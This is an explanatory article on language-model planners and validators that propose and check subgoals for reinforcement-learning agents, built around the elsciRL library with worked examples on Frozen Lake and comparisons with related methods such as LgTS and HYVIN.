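# Language models that check and revise subgoals for reinforcement-learning agents, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

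## What are subgoals, and why does someone have to check them?

In reinforcement learning, a subgoal is an intermediate state that earns an agent extra reward on the way to the goal of its task. Designers use subgoals where success is so rare that an agent would otherwise learn very slowly or not at all. Someone has to choose the subgoals and decide whether the agent has reached them. People used to do both jobs by hand, but researchers have recently tried giving them to language models, which are programs that read and write text. In *elsciRL*, Osborne, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) released a software library in which one language model splits a person's instruction into steps and another checks whether a given state completes each step.

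### An agent on a frozen lake

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the field as a class of methods for sequential decision-making. An agent takes one action after another in an environment, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. One small example is *Frozen Lake*, a practice environment in Gymnasium, a software library that many researchers use. The agent is a player who starts in one corner of a sheet of ice and has to reach the opposite corner without falling into any of four holes.

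| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (goal) |

The state is the situation at a given moment, which here is just the number of the player's square. An action is a move left, down, right or up. The ice is slippery, so by default the player moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. After each action the environment returns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or 0 for anything else, including falling into a hole. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 moves.

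A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward from the starting state s₀:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, R is the reward, T is the last time step of the episode, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. On the frozen lake, the agent can receive a reward of 1 at most once per episode, so this total is the probability of reaching the goal.

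### Rare rewards and completion bonuses

An untrained agent moves more or less at random. Every episode that ends in a hole gives the same reward of zero, whether the agent fell in on the second move or one square short of the goal, so it has nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance. The shortest safe route on the lake takes six moves, so this happens fairly soon. It takes much longer when a task has several stages.

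Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016), in *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, built such a task from three rooms in the video game. The agent had to get around obstacles, pick up a block, break a door and put the block down in the right place, and it received only a small penalty for each step until it finished. A standard learning algorithm never solved the task. An agent that could use four skills, which the researchers had trained separately beforehand, succeeded in 85% to 94% of attempts, depending on the version. The lack of reward along the way was probably not the only cause of the standard algorithm's failure, since Tessler and colleagues also blame walls that looked alike. But the algorithm did solve the task when they gave it extra rewards during training, though far more slowly than the agent with the skills.

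Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, explain the difficulty with a game of two rooms and a locked door. The agent must go to a key, pick it up, go to the door, unlock it and walk to the reward. Early in training a long run of random moves may separate two useful actions, and the single reward at the end gives no hint of which moves mattered. The usual remedy is to pay the agent along the way:

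new reward = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + B(sₜ₊₁)

B is a completion bonus, equal to 1 if the new state completes a subgoal and 0 otherwise. The agent now gets a signal when it picks up the key, long before it first opens the door. Osborne and colleagues give a bonus of this kind during training and remove it during testing, so that the test scores reflect only the original task.

Adding the bonus may change which policies are best. If the extra reward always equals the change in some fixed score of the states, φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ), the policies that were best without it remain the best with it. A flat bonus for reaching a particular state does not generally have that form. Pignatelli and colleagues accept the loss of this guarantee, so a badly placed bonus could draw the agent away from its task.

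### Which states does a sentence describe?

All of this assumes that somebody knows which states earn the bonus. On the frozen lake the goal is square 15, and a designer who wanted a subgoal could name square 14. A person giving instructions in English is more likely to write something like "get past the first hole". The first hole is square 5. Square 6 is past it for a player who came along the top, and square 9 is past it for one who came down the side. Square 10 probably counts either way, but it is unclear whether square 4 does. Nothing in the environment settles which squares count, because it contains only numbered squares, with no English descriptions of them.

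According to Osborne and colleagues, earlier systems needed a person to define completion. The three they cite handled this in rather different ways.

Tessler and colleagues formally describe a skill as a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. They trained each Minecraft skill in its own small room with a fixed ending, such as reaching the exit or breaking the door, so building the room also defined the skill. This takes little work when there are only a handful of skills.

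In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained an agent on 24 tasks, each named by a two-word instruction that combined a verb (find, get, put or stack) with one of six block colours. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of its current task, which requires a condition in the game's code for each kind of task. One condition per verb, with the colour filled in, covers all 24 tasks. People also decided which tasks the agent would learn at each stage.

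This arrangement doesn't work for subgoals written in free-form language. In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) recorded 5,392 strategy games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. The games produced 76,045 instructions, 50,669 of them distinct, which is too many to write a test for each. Some would be unsuited to a test anyway. For example, "If attacked retreat south" has no obvious moment of completion if the attack never comes.

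This project's data pair each instruction with the actions the second player then took, and the model learned by imitation when a human would issue the next instruction. The players' sense that an instruction was finished therefore reached the model only through the timing of the next one. Osborne and colleagues describe this loosely when they say that the project labelled completion by having a human play the game. The closest thing to an explicit test was a set of scripts for screening novice players, which checked, for example, that a player told to build a barracks took the corresponding action. Those scripts covered a fixed list of instructions the researchers had written in advance.

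### Matching by similarity

One way to avoid writing a test for every sentence is to describe the states in words too, then look for the description closest to the instruction. A language adapter is a rule or a model that turns an environment state into text. To compare two texts, a program first turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). The simplest method, the bag of words, counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. A text embedding is a vector computed by a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, even when they share few words.

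The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ bᵢ²) )

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When the vectors are word counts, a sentence with the opposite meaning can score far higher than a rough paraphrase. "The door is open" and "you unlocked the gate" each have four words and share one, so their similarity is 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. "The door is open" and "the door is not open" share four words, so their similarity is 4 / (2 × √5), or about 0.89.

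A good embedding should fix much of this, particularly for the paraphrase. But it still measures how similar two texts are, and a description can closely resemble an instruction without the state fulfilling it. The search also always returns the highest-scoring state, with any embedding, even if the agent has never reached a state that fulfils the step. The matched state is therefore a candidate that something still has to accept or reject.

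### Two kinds of check, four outcomes

A ground-truth checker is a program that reads the environment's actual state. For the frozen lake, it is one line of code that checks whether the player is on square 15. The checker is as reliable as the condition it tests, but someone has to write that condition first, which is impractical when instructions are free-form.

A language-model judge doesn't need such a condition. It takes the step and a description of the state, both as text, and returns a verdict. For example, Pignatelli and colleagues gave language models two successive screens of the key-and-door game drawn in typed characters, with a legend for the symbols, and asked them to mark "pick up the key" and "unlock the door" as true or false. The same model can judge any sentence in any environment that has a text description. Its verdict can be wrong, however, and is based only on the text.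 If the adapter's description leaves out whether the door is locked, the verdict on that point is a guess.

Each verdict has one of four outcomes.

| | The state completes the step | The state does not complete the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Judge rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

A false rejection wastes time because the system discards a good match and may reword a step unnecessarily. After a false acceptance, the agent gets a bonus for reaching the wrong place, and the mistake may go unnoticed for the rest of training.

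For anyone who relies on acceptances, the figure to know is precision, the share of "completed" verdicts that are correct. It depends on the judge and also on what the judge has to look at. Let π be the share of candidates that are right, t the rate at which the judge accepts right ones, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Right candidates that get through make up πt of the total and wrong ones make up (1 − π)f, so

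precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If 50 candidates in 100 are right, it accepts on average 47.5 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so its precision is 47.5 / 57.5, or 83%. If only 20 in 100 are right, it accepts 19 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 19 / 35, or 54%. The same judge is less precise in the second case because fewer of the steps and matches it receives are right.

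When most candidates are wrong, as in the second case, precision depends mostly on how often the judge rejects the wrong ones. Raising t until the judge accepted every right candidate would increase precision only from 54% to 56%. Cutting f, the rate at which it accepts wrong candidates, from 20% to 5% would bring precision back to 83%.

The results of Pignatelli and colleagues show how much the mix of candidates can inflate a judge's precision. They deliberately balanced their 256 test cases so that 171 of them, about two thirds, achieved a subgoal according to a human annotator. When the models saw the full game screen and a list of the subgoals, the one with the best overall score, Mixtral 8x7B, accepted 124 of the 171 achievements and 38 of the other 85 cases. That is a precision of 77%, but a judge that accepted everything would have scored 67%. If only a fifth of the candidates were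 real achievements, the formula would give a precision of 29% for the same acceptance rates. Newer models may well have much better rates, but their precision will depend on the mix in the same way. In ordinary play, where an agent might make dozens of moves for each key it picks up, the share of real achievements would be lower than a fifth.

The formula also treats f as a fixed property of the judge, which overstates the judge's reliability. A similarity search passes on the states whose descriptions look most like the step, so the wrong candidates that reach the judge will tend to be near misses. A false-acceptance rate measured on randomly chosen wrong states probably underestimates how often the judge would accept these.

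## How does the loop of splitting, matching, checking and revising work?

The loop in elsciRL grew out of a method in Philip Osborne's 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Manchester, *Improving Real-World Reinforcement Learning by Self Completing Human Instructions on Rule Defined Language*. The method used rules to turn each state of the environment into text, then searched for the state whose text best matched what a person had written. It did not use language models to plan or judge. The instructions are "self-completing" because the search finds a candidate for the state that completes them, so nobody has to label such states in advance.

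Osborne and colleagues rebuilt the elsciRL software so that language models describe states, split up the user's instruction and check the matches. They also added a browser-based graphical interface, which still uses the older method by default. Unless the user switches on the planner, the program compares the user's own words with the descriptions and shows the best match for the user to confirm.

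### The procedure

With the planner switched on, the full procedure runs as follows.

1. Before training, the program collects a set of states, either by exploring the environment at random or from a list that someone has prepared.
2. The language adapter describes each state in words, and the program stores the description together with the state.
3. The user writes an instruction, and the planner splits it into steps.
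4. The program computes the cosine similarity between a step and every stored description. The state with the highest score is the matched state.
5. The validator says whether the matched state completes the step.
6. If the validator rejects the match, the program penalises that match in the search, and the language model rewrites the step in wording closer to the environment's own descriptions.
7. The program repeats stages 4 to 6 until the validator accepts a match or the number of rounds reaches a limit.
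8. The user confirms the match.
9. The program stores the confirmed state as a subgoal. The agent earns a completion bonus for reaching it in training, and the program removes the bonus for testing.

Stage 4 is easy to write as a formula. If D is the set of collected states, f the language adapter, e the encoder that turns text into a vector, and u the step, then

matched state = the s in D that maximises cos( e(u), e(f(s)) )

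The step and the descriptions must go through the same encoder for the comparison to be meaningful. Osborne and colleagues allow anything from a bag of words to a text embedding, and they used MiniLM, a small embedding model, in their experiments. They chose cosine similarity "for now" and list other ways of matching as future work.

All the judging happens before the agent starts to learn. The validator gives one verdict per round, and once the user confirms a match, training needs no further verdicts, however long it lasts. This keeps the cost down, but a wrong match that the user confirms stays in place throughout training.

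### States the search never sees

The search can only return a state that the program has already collected. According to Osborne and colleagues, the program could gather states while the agent trains, but collecting them beforehand saves computing time. They think collecting states beforehand suits problems where people know which states can occur but not which ones lead to good outcomes. Their example is a recommender system, where the possible states are combinations of items.

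A complete list of that kind soon becomes very long. If each item can be either in or out of the recommendation, ten items give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. Random exploration avoids the list but tends to miss the states that are hardest to reach, which are often the ones the user cares about.

Even on the frozen lake, the collected set can lack the goal, square 15. A player who moves at random on the slippery ice reaches it in about 1.4% of episodes, so fifty random episodes have roughly an even chance of never reaching it. If the user then asks for square 15, no rewording can help, and the validator can at best reject every candidate until the rounds run out.

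### What a description leaves out

Osborne and colleagues define the adapter as a function f from the set of states S to a set of descriptions O, with |S| ≥ |O|, and there are usually fewer descriptions than states. In their example, a patient is 190 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and has a slim build. The adapter turns the numbers into words such as "tall" and "normal weight", so a patient of 192 cm could easily get the same description. Their finished sentence describes a tall male "of normal height", presumably a slip for weight. A reader who had only that sentence could tell that something was wrong but could not work out the patient's weight.

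If an adapter for the frozen lake lists only the holes directly next to the player, the twelve squares without holes share six descriptions.

| Description | Squares |
|---|---|
| No hole next to you | 0, 2, 14 |
| Hole below you | 1, 3, 8 |
| Hole to your right | 4, 10 |
| Hole above you | 9, 15 |
| Hole to your left | 13 |
| Holes to your left and right | 6 |

The start, square 0, has the same description as square 14, which is right beside the goal, so the two squares get identical similarity scores for any step. A program that takes the first of several tied states would choose the start, and one that takes all of them would reward the agent for being at the start. The validator can't break the tie if it reads only the description, because it would see the same text for both squares. This adapter is deliberately crude, and adding each square's row and column would give all twelve squares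 different descriptions. But a user who writes "get close to the present" doesn't think in rows and columns, so the extra detail might not help the search much.

Adapters in elsciRL describe states using either rules or a language model. Rules work well where the layout is simple. For example, the maze environment that Osborne and colleagues borrowed from earlier research uses rules to produce phrases such as "A wall is on your left". A language model can write the description from the current state, the agent's previous actions and the actions now available to it. To save time, the program stores the model's first description of each state and reuses it.

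That shortcut makes the descriptions consistent, but it also preserves any mistake. If the model puts a wall on the wrong side the first time it describes a position, the search and the validator will both rely on the misplaced wall. The stored text may also depend on how the agent arrived on its first visit, because the model's input includes the previous actions. Osborne and colleagues used descriptions of this second kind, written by Meta's language model Llama 3.2, for the instruction-following experiments.

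### An example with word counts

In Classroom, one of the library's environments, the agent moves on a grid and has to get a piece of paper to the teacher without passing a disruptive student. The following example includes that student, but its phrases are invented and it is not taken from the experiments. It uses the bag of words to keep the arithmetic short; MiniLM would give different numbers.

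Suppose the planner writes the step "away from student", and the program has collected two states. The adapter describes one as "next to student" and the other as "next to wall". Each phrase has three different words, so each vector has length √3. The step shares one word with the first description and none with the second:

cos("away from student", "next to student") = 1 / (√3 × √3) ≈ 0.33

cos("away from student", "next to wall") = 0 / (√3 × √3) = 0

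The search matches the step "away from student" to the state "next to student", which is where the step tells the agent not to be. It picks this state because both phrases contain the word "student". The validator then has to catch the mistake. A language model should reject the match because it can use the meaning of words like "away", which the search ignores.

### What happens after a rejection

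After a rejection, the program gives the matching algorithm what Osborne and colleagues call a "small negative reinforcement", which changes the ranking of the states and makes the rejected match less likely to come up again. The language model also reflects on its step and rewrites it, which changes the target of the search.

For the exact adjustment, Osborne and colleagues refer to the thesis. The simplest version would subtract a fixed amount p from a state's score each time the validator rejects it:

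score(s) = cos( e(u), e(f(s)) ) − p × (number of rejections of s)

In the classroom example, the wrong state starts 0.33 ahead of the right one. If the penalty p is 0.5, one rejection by the validator puts the right state ahead. If p is 0.1, it takes four rejections. If p is 0.05, it takes seven, so a loop limited to five rounds would stop before the right state reached the validator.

If the validator wrongly rejects a good match, a large penalty rules that state out at once, while with a small penalty the state may come up again. The right penalty size depends on how often the validator rejects good matches and how often it accepts bad ones. It also depends on the encoder, because different encoders spread the scores differently.

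The language model rewrites the step based on "the language structure provided by the environment". In the example, every description begins with "next to", so a rewritten step might use the same words. Here are the scores for two possible rewrites, before any penalty.

| Wording of the step | Score of "next to student" | Score of "next to wall" |
|---|---|---|
| away from student | 0.33 | 0 |
| not next to student | 0.87 | 0.58 |
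| next to wall | 0.67 | 1.00 |

"Not next to student" is the more faithful rewrite of the step, but it makes the search favor the wrong state more strongly. The new step shares three words with that state's description, and the search counts "not" as just another word. A penalty of 0.1 would have to apply three times to reverse the ranking.

"Next to wall" identifies the right state immediately, but the user never asked for a wall. If another square is next to both a wall and the student, and the adapter mentions only the wall, that square fits the new step but not the user's request. If the validator compares the state only with the rewritten step, it would have no reason to reject that square. Osborne and colleagues don't mention checking the new wording against the user's original sentence, so a step could in principle drift from its original meaning over several rounds, even if every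 verdict is correct for the current wording. Each extra round is also another opportunity for a false acceptance. Experiments are needed to show how often this kind of revision helps or harms, and a later section discusses them.

### What one state cannot show

The search and the validator both work on one state at a time, which limits the kinds of step they can handle. One published step for the Classroom environment is to hand over the paper "while avoiding contact with the punk student", and the search matched it to position [3,3]. That position doesn't show whether the agent avoided the student on the way, so a validator that accepts the match has checked the destination at most. The agent earns the same bonus at [3,3] whichever route it took.

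The search also treats each step separately, so two steps can end up with the same matched state. This happened in the Double-T maze, which starts at [1,1] and has its goal at [8,6]. The planner produced one step about choosing the correct direction on the outer track and another about moving to the end of a track. Osborne and colleagues report position [7,6], right beside the goal, as the best match for both. The two-step plan therefore gives the agent only one position to reach, with no intermediate subgoal on the way there. A check of the whole plan could have flagged the duplicate, but the validator, as Osborne and colleagues describe it, checks one match at a time.

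### Where the user comes in

In the published procedure, the validator filters candidates "prior to any human check", as Osborne and colleagues put it. A matched state becomes a subgoal only if the user confirms it, so the validator does not replace the user's judgment.

The user knows what the original instruction was meant to achieve, which must otherwise be inferred from its text. The user may also be able to see the environment. Someone who sees the player at the start of the frozen lake will not mistake that position for square 14, even if the two share a description. A user who confirms carefully can therefore catch false acceptances, errors in the adapter's descriptions, and steps whose meaning changed when they were rewritten.

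False rejections are harder for the user to catch. If the validator rejects a good match and then accepts a poorer one, the user sees only the poorer one, which may look acceptable on its own. To notice the error, the user would need to see the rejected matches too, and Osborne and colleagues don't say that the loop shows them. They also don't explain what happens when the user refuses a match, or what the user sees if the validator has accepted nothing by the last round.

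Users can confirm matches quickly in environments this small. Osborne and colleagues say they could confirm that the published matches were valid because the environments were so simple. In the recommender system with a billion combinations, the user would have to judge an unfamiliar state from a description or a list of items, and would probably rely much more on the validator.

### From a confirmed state to a bonus

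The program stores a subgoal as the underlying numeric state and discards the wording. The agent then trains on the steps in the plan's order for a limited number of episodes.

The program awards the bonus by comparing the agent's new state with the stored one, so it makes no mistakes about whether the agent has reached that state. The only uncertainty is whether the stored state is the right one to check for. Because the program compares states, the agent also doesn't need to understand language. Osborne and colleagues point out that an agent can use the subgoals whichever adapter it trains with, including one that reads only the numeric state.

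An exact state can be narrower than what the user meant. Several squares of the frozen lake fit "get past the first hole", but if the loop stores only square 6, an agent that goes down the side of the board earns no bonus for doing what the user asked. Osborne and colleagues allow for "the state (or states)" that complete an instruction, so the program can store several, but they don't explain how it decides to include more than the best match.

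Agents get no bonus during testing, so a badly chosen subgoal can't directly inflate an agent's test score, but the agent can still learn bad habits from it during training. The test results were mixed.

### Settings that the paper leaves open

Several details of the loop have a large effect on how it behaves, and Osborne and colleagues give no exact values for them.

| Detail | What the paper gives | What depends on it |
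|---|---|---|
| Penalty after a rejection | "small" | How soon a different state reaches the validator |
| Limit on rounds | "arbitrary" | How many candidates the validator can reject before the loop stops |
| Validator's prompt | Its purpose, but no wording | What the validator reads, and how readily it accepts |
| Size of the completion bonus | No figure | How strongly a subgoal competes with the task's own reward |

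The prompt is probably the most important omission for judging how far to trust the verdicts. A validator could detect that a rewritten step has changed the meaning of the user's original instruction only if it receives that instruction, not just the latest wording. The phrasing of the question may matter too, because asking whether a state "matches" a step is a looser test than asking whether it completes the step, and Osborne and colleagues use both words to describe the validator's task.

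The paper also doesn't make clear how separate the validator is. It describes the validator as "a separate LLM model", but Llama 3.2 filled every language-model role in the experiments. Most likely, the program called the same model again with a different prompt. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the paper doesn't specify which one Osborne and colleagues used or whether it was the same for each role. If it was, one model described the states, wrote the steps, judged the matches and rewrote the steps it had rejected. Only the similarity search ran on something else. A misunderstanding by the model could then affect all four jobs. A later section discusses whether a separate call is enough to catch such errors.

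The library's code is public, so anyone can inspect the settings, but the version matters. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists version 0.3.6 on 5 July 2025, six days before the date on the paper, and version 0.4.0 on 8 December 2025. The paper's installation command doesn't name a version, so running it now installs a later release than the one that was current when the paper appeared. The PyPI page for 0.4.0 doesn't explain what changed. Version 0.3.6 is therefore the better place to look for the settings behind the published runs, although Osborne and colleagues don't state which version they used.

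## How good are the steps that a language model writes?

The validator can only check the steps it receives. Before the search matches anything, a step can already be missing, impossible, or written so that no single state could complete it.

In the game with a key and a locked door, a planner might write "go to the door", "open the door" and "walk to the goal", and leave out picking up the key. The loop can't detect this omission, and all three steps may get good matches. The agent then earns no bonus for picking up the key, although it needs the key to open the door.

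The planner may also write a step that the environment doesn't allow, such as breaking down a door that only opens with a key. According to *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026), language models often violate an environment's constraints when they can't observe a condition that an action depends on. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such subgoals "semantically plausible but infeasible". The program can't match such a step correctly, just as it can't correctly match a step that describes a state it never collected.

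Finally, a step can state a rule or an action. "Avoid the lava" is a rule about the whole route, like the elsciRL step about avoiding the disruptive student. "Turn left" is an action. The state contains the direction the player faces but not how the player came to face it. A player facing north may have turned left from the east, turned right from the west, or started that way.

### An audit of twenty plans

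In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) tested a planner on its own before using it in training. They wrote the correct subgoals by hand for 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with keys, doors and coloured objects. The planner was Qwen-2.5 14B, a fairly small language model from 2024. They gave it the task and a short description of the current state, and asked for at most 12 subgoals, written as short commands.

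The model produced a readable list of steps every time. On average, the list covered 54.8% of the true subgoals. It had 8.0 steps on average, compared with about 3.6 true subgoals per task, and 5.3 of those steps matched no true subgoal.

These figures depend on a simple grading rule. A step matches a true subgoal if it contains at least half of the subgoal's content words (words of three or more letters, excluding common ones such as "the"). Matches count towards coverage only if they come in the right order.

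Suppose the true subgoal is "pick up the yellow key", whose content words are "pick", "yellow" and "key". The step "grab the key" contains one of the three and fails, even if there is only one key in the room. "Drop the yellow key" contains two and passes, although the task needs the opposite. The rule can therefore underrate a plan by missing paraphrases, or overrate it by accepting the wrong action on the right object. It also penalises a plan that collects two objects in a different order from the answer key, even when either order would work. It does not test whether the agent could carry out a step.

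Surplus steps aren't necessarily wrong. Hounwanou and colleagues give "Turn left to face the wall" as a typical one, and such a turn may well be part of a correct route, even though it isn't a useful subgoal. The true coverage could be noticeably higher or lower than 54.8%, and testing one small model on 20 tasks provides little evidence of how well the best current models would do.

A small training trial followed the audit, using the same planner on a key-and-door task. A program was supposed to move the agent on to the next step whenever an event in the game matched a keyword pattern such as "pick up X" or "unlock the door". In three runs of 30,000 moves each, the program never moved the agent on. The planner kept writing steps like "Turn left to face east again", for which the program had no pattern, so the agent spent every episode on its first step.

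The agent with a plan succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, and the same algorithm without a plan succeeded in 28.1%. That gap means little, because the confidence intervals overlap and the task normally takes about 500,000 moves to learn. It is more informative that the agent made no progress through its plans. elsciRL would have found some match for the same step, and the validator would then have had to reject it.

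### Small changes to a task

Larger models can do much better, but not reliably. In *Words as Beacons*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024) gave three open models the full layout of 1,000 levels from each of six MiniGrid environments and compared the models' subgoals with the correct ones. The environments form three pairs, each with an easier and a harder version. These are the results for Llama 3 70B, the strongest model overall, when it had to name the right objects in the right order.

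| Environment | Correct subgoals | Fully correct plans, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two connected rooms | 93.0% | 871 |
| Four connected rooms | 54.8% | 166 |
| Key corridor, small rooms | 98.5% | 963 |
| Key corridor, larger rooms | 93.2% | 806 |
| Locked door, key hidden in a box | 98.8% | 986 |
| The same, with a ball blocking the door | 48.6% | 0 |

For one model, an extra obstacle reduced the number of fully correct plans from 986 to none. The other two models produced 1 and 14. A correct plan for the blocked door has four subgoals instead of three, so the models probably left out the subgoal involving the ball. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues don't break the errors down by type, though. Because the grading depends on order, one missing subgoal may also have made later ones count as wrong.

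These models are now old, and newer ones may handle the ball easily. But someone who had tested Llama 3 only on the unblocked door would have had good reason to trust its plans, and would not have seen that they fail when the ball blocks the door.

### Restricting the planner to a list

One remedy is to let the planner choose only from goals that a program can recognise. In the MiniGrid study, for example, each object subgoal names a door, key, ball, box or goal, along with its colour and state. This rules out "turn left" and "avoid the lava". It only partly prevents impossible steps, since the list can include a yellow key when the level doesn't contain one. It doesn't prevent the planner from leaving out steps, as in the blocked door example.

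*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate version, in which the language model writes a reusable program that selects goals from a task-specific set of valid instructions. The program reads the current state and returns several goals with priority weights that add up to 1. The model updates these priorities every 2 million moves, so it runs far less often than a planner that writes new goals during play.

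The method scored 33.8% after 5 million moves in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements that range from collecting wood to finding a diamond. By comparison, ELLM, an earlier method that keeps asking a language model for goals, scored 28.4%, and a standard algorithm with no language model scored 24.8%. The score is an average that gives extra weight to improvement on rarely completed achievements.

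The restricted goals don't fully explain this result, because the method also blocks actions that the language model labels irrelevant to the current goals. In a longer test of 10 million moves, the score fell from 43.9% to 40.0% without this blocking, and to 35.3% without the priorities. Qi and colleagues didn't test a version with unrestricted goals, so the benefit of the restriction itself is unknown.

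The drawback of using a list of valid goals is clearer. Somebody has to decide which goals belong on it and how a program will recognise them, and elsciRL was meant to avoid that work. A user who types "get past the first hole" gets no help if that goal isn't on the list.

### Asking for several routes

In *LgTS*, Shukla, Velasquez and colleagues (2023) ask a language model, Llama 2, for several routes to the goal and use training to find one that works, rather than assuming that the model's first plan is right.

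The prompt lists the objects in the environment, the conditions that the agent can detect (such as holding something), the start and the goal. Each route in the answer is an ordered list of subgoals. A program merges the routes into a graph in which each link leads from one subgoal to another, and the agent learns a separate policy for each link it practises. A second algorithm, the "teacher", decides which link the agent should practise next. It keeps a score Q for each one and updates it after every short burst of practice:

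Q ← αg + (1 − α)Q

Here g is the agent's average reward in the latest burst, and α sets how quickly the score changes. The teacher mostly chooses the link with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. Once the agent can reliably reach a subgoal, the teacher drops any other links to it. Links that are too hard or impossible get little practice because their scores stay low.

The main test had two keys, a locked door, a goal and some lava to avoid. With four routes from Llama 2, the agent succeeded 92% of the time after about 4.0 million moves. With a correct graph supplied in advance, it reached 94% after about 2.7 million. The language model's imperfect routes therefore lengthened training by about half but hardly affected the final success rate. An agent that learned without subgoals still had a success rate of zero after 50 million moves.

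The method succeeded less often when Shukla and colleagues made planning harder. Its success rate fell to 84% when they added irrelevant objects such as apples and plates, and to 81% when they replaced some words in the prompt with synonyms, such as "gate" for "door". In a longer search-and-rescue task, the success rate was 76%, compared with 87% with the correct graph.

With only one or two routes, training took many more moves and success was low. This may also be a problem for elsciRL, because its planner writes a single plan. Extra routes help with missing and impossible steps, but only if at least one route is complete and feasible. Even with extra routes, LgTS needs a ground-truth checker, a program that reads which conditions are true in each state.

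Shukla and colleagues also compared planners on a harder version of the rescue task by counting how many changes would turn each planner's graph into the correct one. Llama 2's graph needed 7.3 changes on average and GPT-4's needed 5.1. Telling Llama 2 which actions applied to which objects reduced its average to 4.6, a slightly larger improvement than switching to GPT-4.

### Testing a plan by training on it

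In *Self-driven Grounding*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023) treat each plan as a hypothesis. They published the method again in 2024 as HYVIN, in *Hypothesis, Verification, and Induction*. The method runs in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions.

The language model, GPT-3.5, writes the steps and a short program to check each one. For "put the red key next to the red ball", it wrote six steps: find the key, go next to it, pick it up, find the ball, go next to it, and put the key down beside it. The check for the third step returns true if the agent is carrying the red key. The system then trains a separate policy for each step and rewards it whenever that step's check returns true. A plan passes if, within 3,000 moves, the agent completes every step and the environment registers the whole task as done.

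This test can expose a missing step, an impossible step or a faulty check. If every check returns true but the task is unfinished, the plan or at least one check is wrong. The test needs a ground-truth checker for the whole task, but not for each step.

The system groups steps from successful plans by cosine similarity and trains a reusable skill for each group. The language model can then write programs that call these skills. Peng and colleagues tested the system with and without these skills on 100 new instructions of each kind.

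| Kind of instruction | Plan and test only | With reusable skills |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| Pick up an object | 73.8% | 92.9% |
| Put one object next to another | 85.4% | 91.9% |
| Open a door in a nine-room maze | 62.5% | 92.4% |
| Several of these commands combined | 13.5% | 78.9% |
| Any sentence in BabyAI's grammar | 8.6% | 75.9% |

The middle column is more informative about the plans themselves. They usually worked for simple commands and rarely for complex ones. Even the success on simple commands was partly due to people, who explained in the prompt how to break down each basic type of task. For "put X next to Y", the steps were to pick up X, find Y and then put X beside it.

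On the hardest instructions, the full system reached 75.9%, close to the 77% that the 2024 paper reports for an agent trained on a million demonstrations. The 2023 version reports 84.3% for that agent, which makes the system's result look less impressive. The system reached 85.9% with GPT-4 in place of GPT-3.5.

A plan that fails the test may still be a good one. Peng and colleagues also tried the method on Crafter, the game that Craftax-Classic reproduces, with a limit of 50,000 moves. The agent passed the test 66.9% of the time when it had to collect wood, 25.8% when it had to get from wood to stone, and 2.1% when it had to get from stone to iron. Iron can be obtained in Crafter, so many of the stone-to-iron plans may have been sound but too hard to learn in the time allowed. Such false rejections also waste a lot of training time, because the agent has to train before the system can reject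 a plan.

Checking the plan before training would save compute. In *LLMV-AgE* (2025), Chi, Zhao and colleagues check whether subgoals make sense and whether the environment allows them, then refine the plans that fail. They report that this made exploration in Crafter significantly more efficient. Separating the two checks is sensible because a coherent step can still be impossible. But a feasibility check made before training is limited by the checker's knowledge of the environment, and the planner often lacked that same knowledge.

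### Position, object or sentence?

Even a correct subgoal can be hard for an agent to use. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues gave agents the same kind of guidance in three forms: a position relative to the agent, an object described by its type, colour and state, or a sentence that MiniLM turned into a vector of 384 numbers.

Subgoals worked best when they were expressed as objects rather than as positions or sentences. In the key corridor with larger rooms, agents struggled to learn from positions even when every position was correct, because walls often blocked the direct path. Sentences gave the agent a much larger input to interpret, and the language model could phrase the same subgoal in many ways.

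The comparison wasn't entirely fair to sentences. Agents given positions or objects trained on freshly generated levels with simulated versions of the language models' mistakes, while agents given sentences trained only on the limited set of levels for which the researchers had collected the model's actual output. The simulated mistakes also favoured objects somewhat, since a wrong object always existed in the level, while a wrong position could be inside a wall. But that can't explain why positions failed in the larger key corridor, because they failed there even without any mistakes.

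Agents didn't always need to see the subgoal. When Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues hid the object subgoals but kept the bonus for completing them, agents learned about as well as before. Agents that saw the subgoals but received no bonus failed on the tasks with the most distant rewards. This is encouraging for elsciRL, which discards the wording of a step once the user has confirmed a match.

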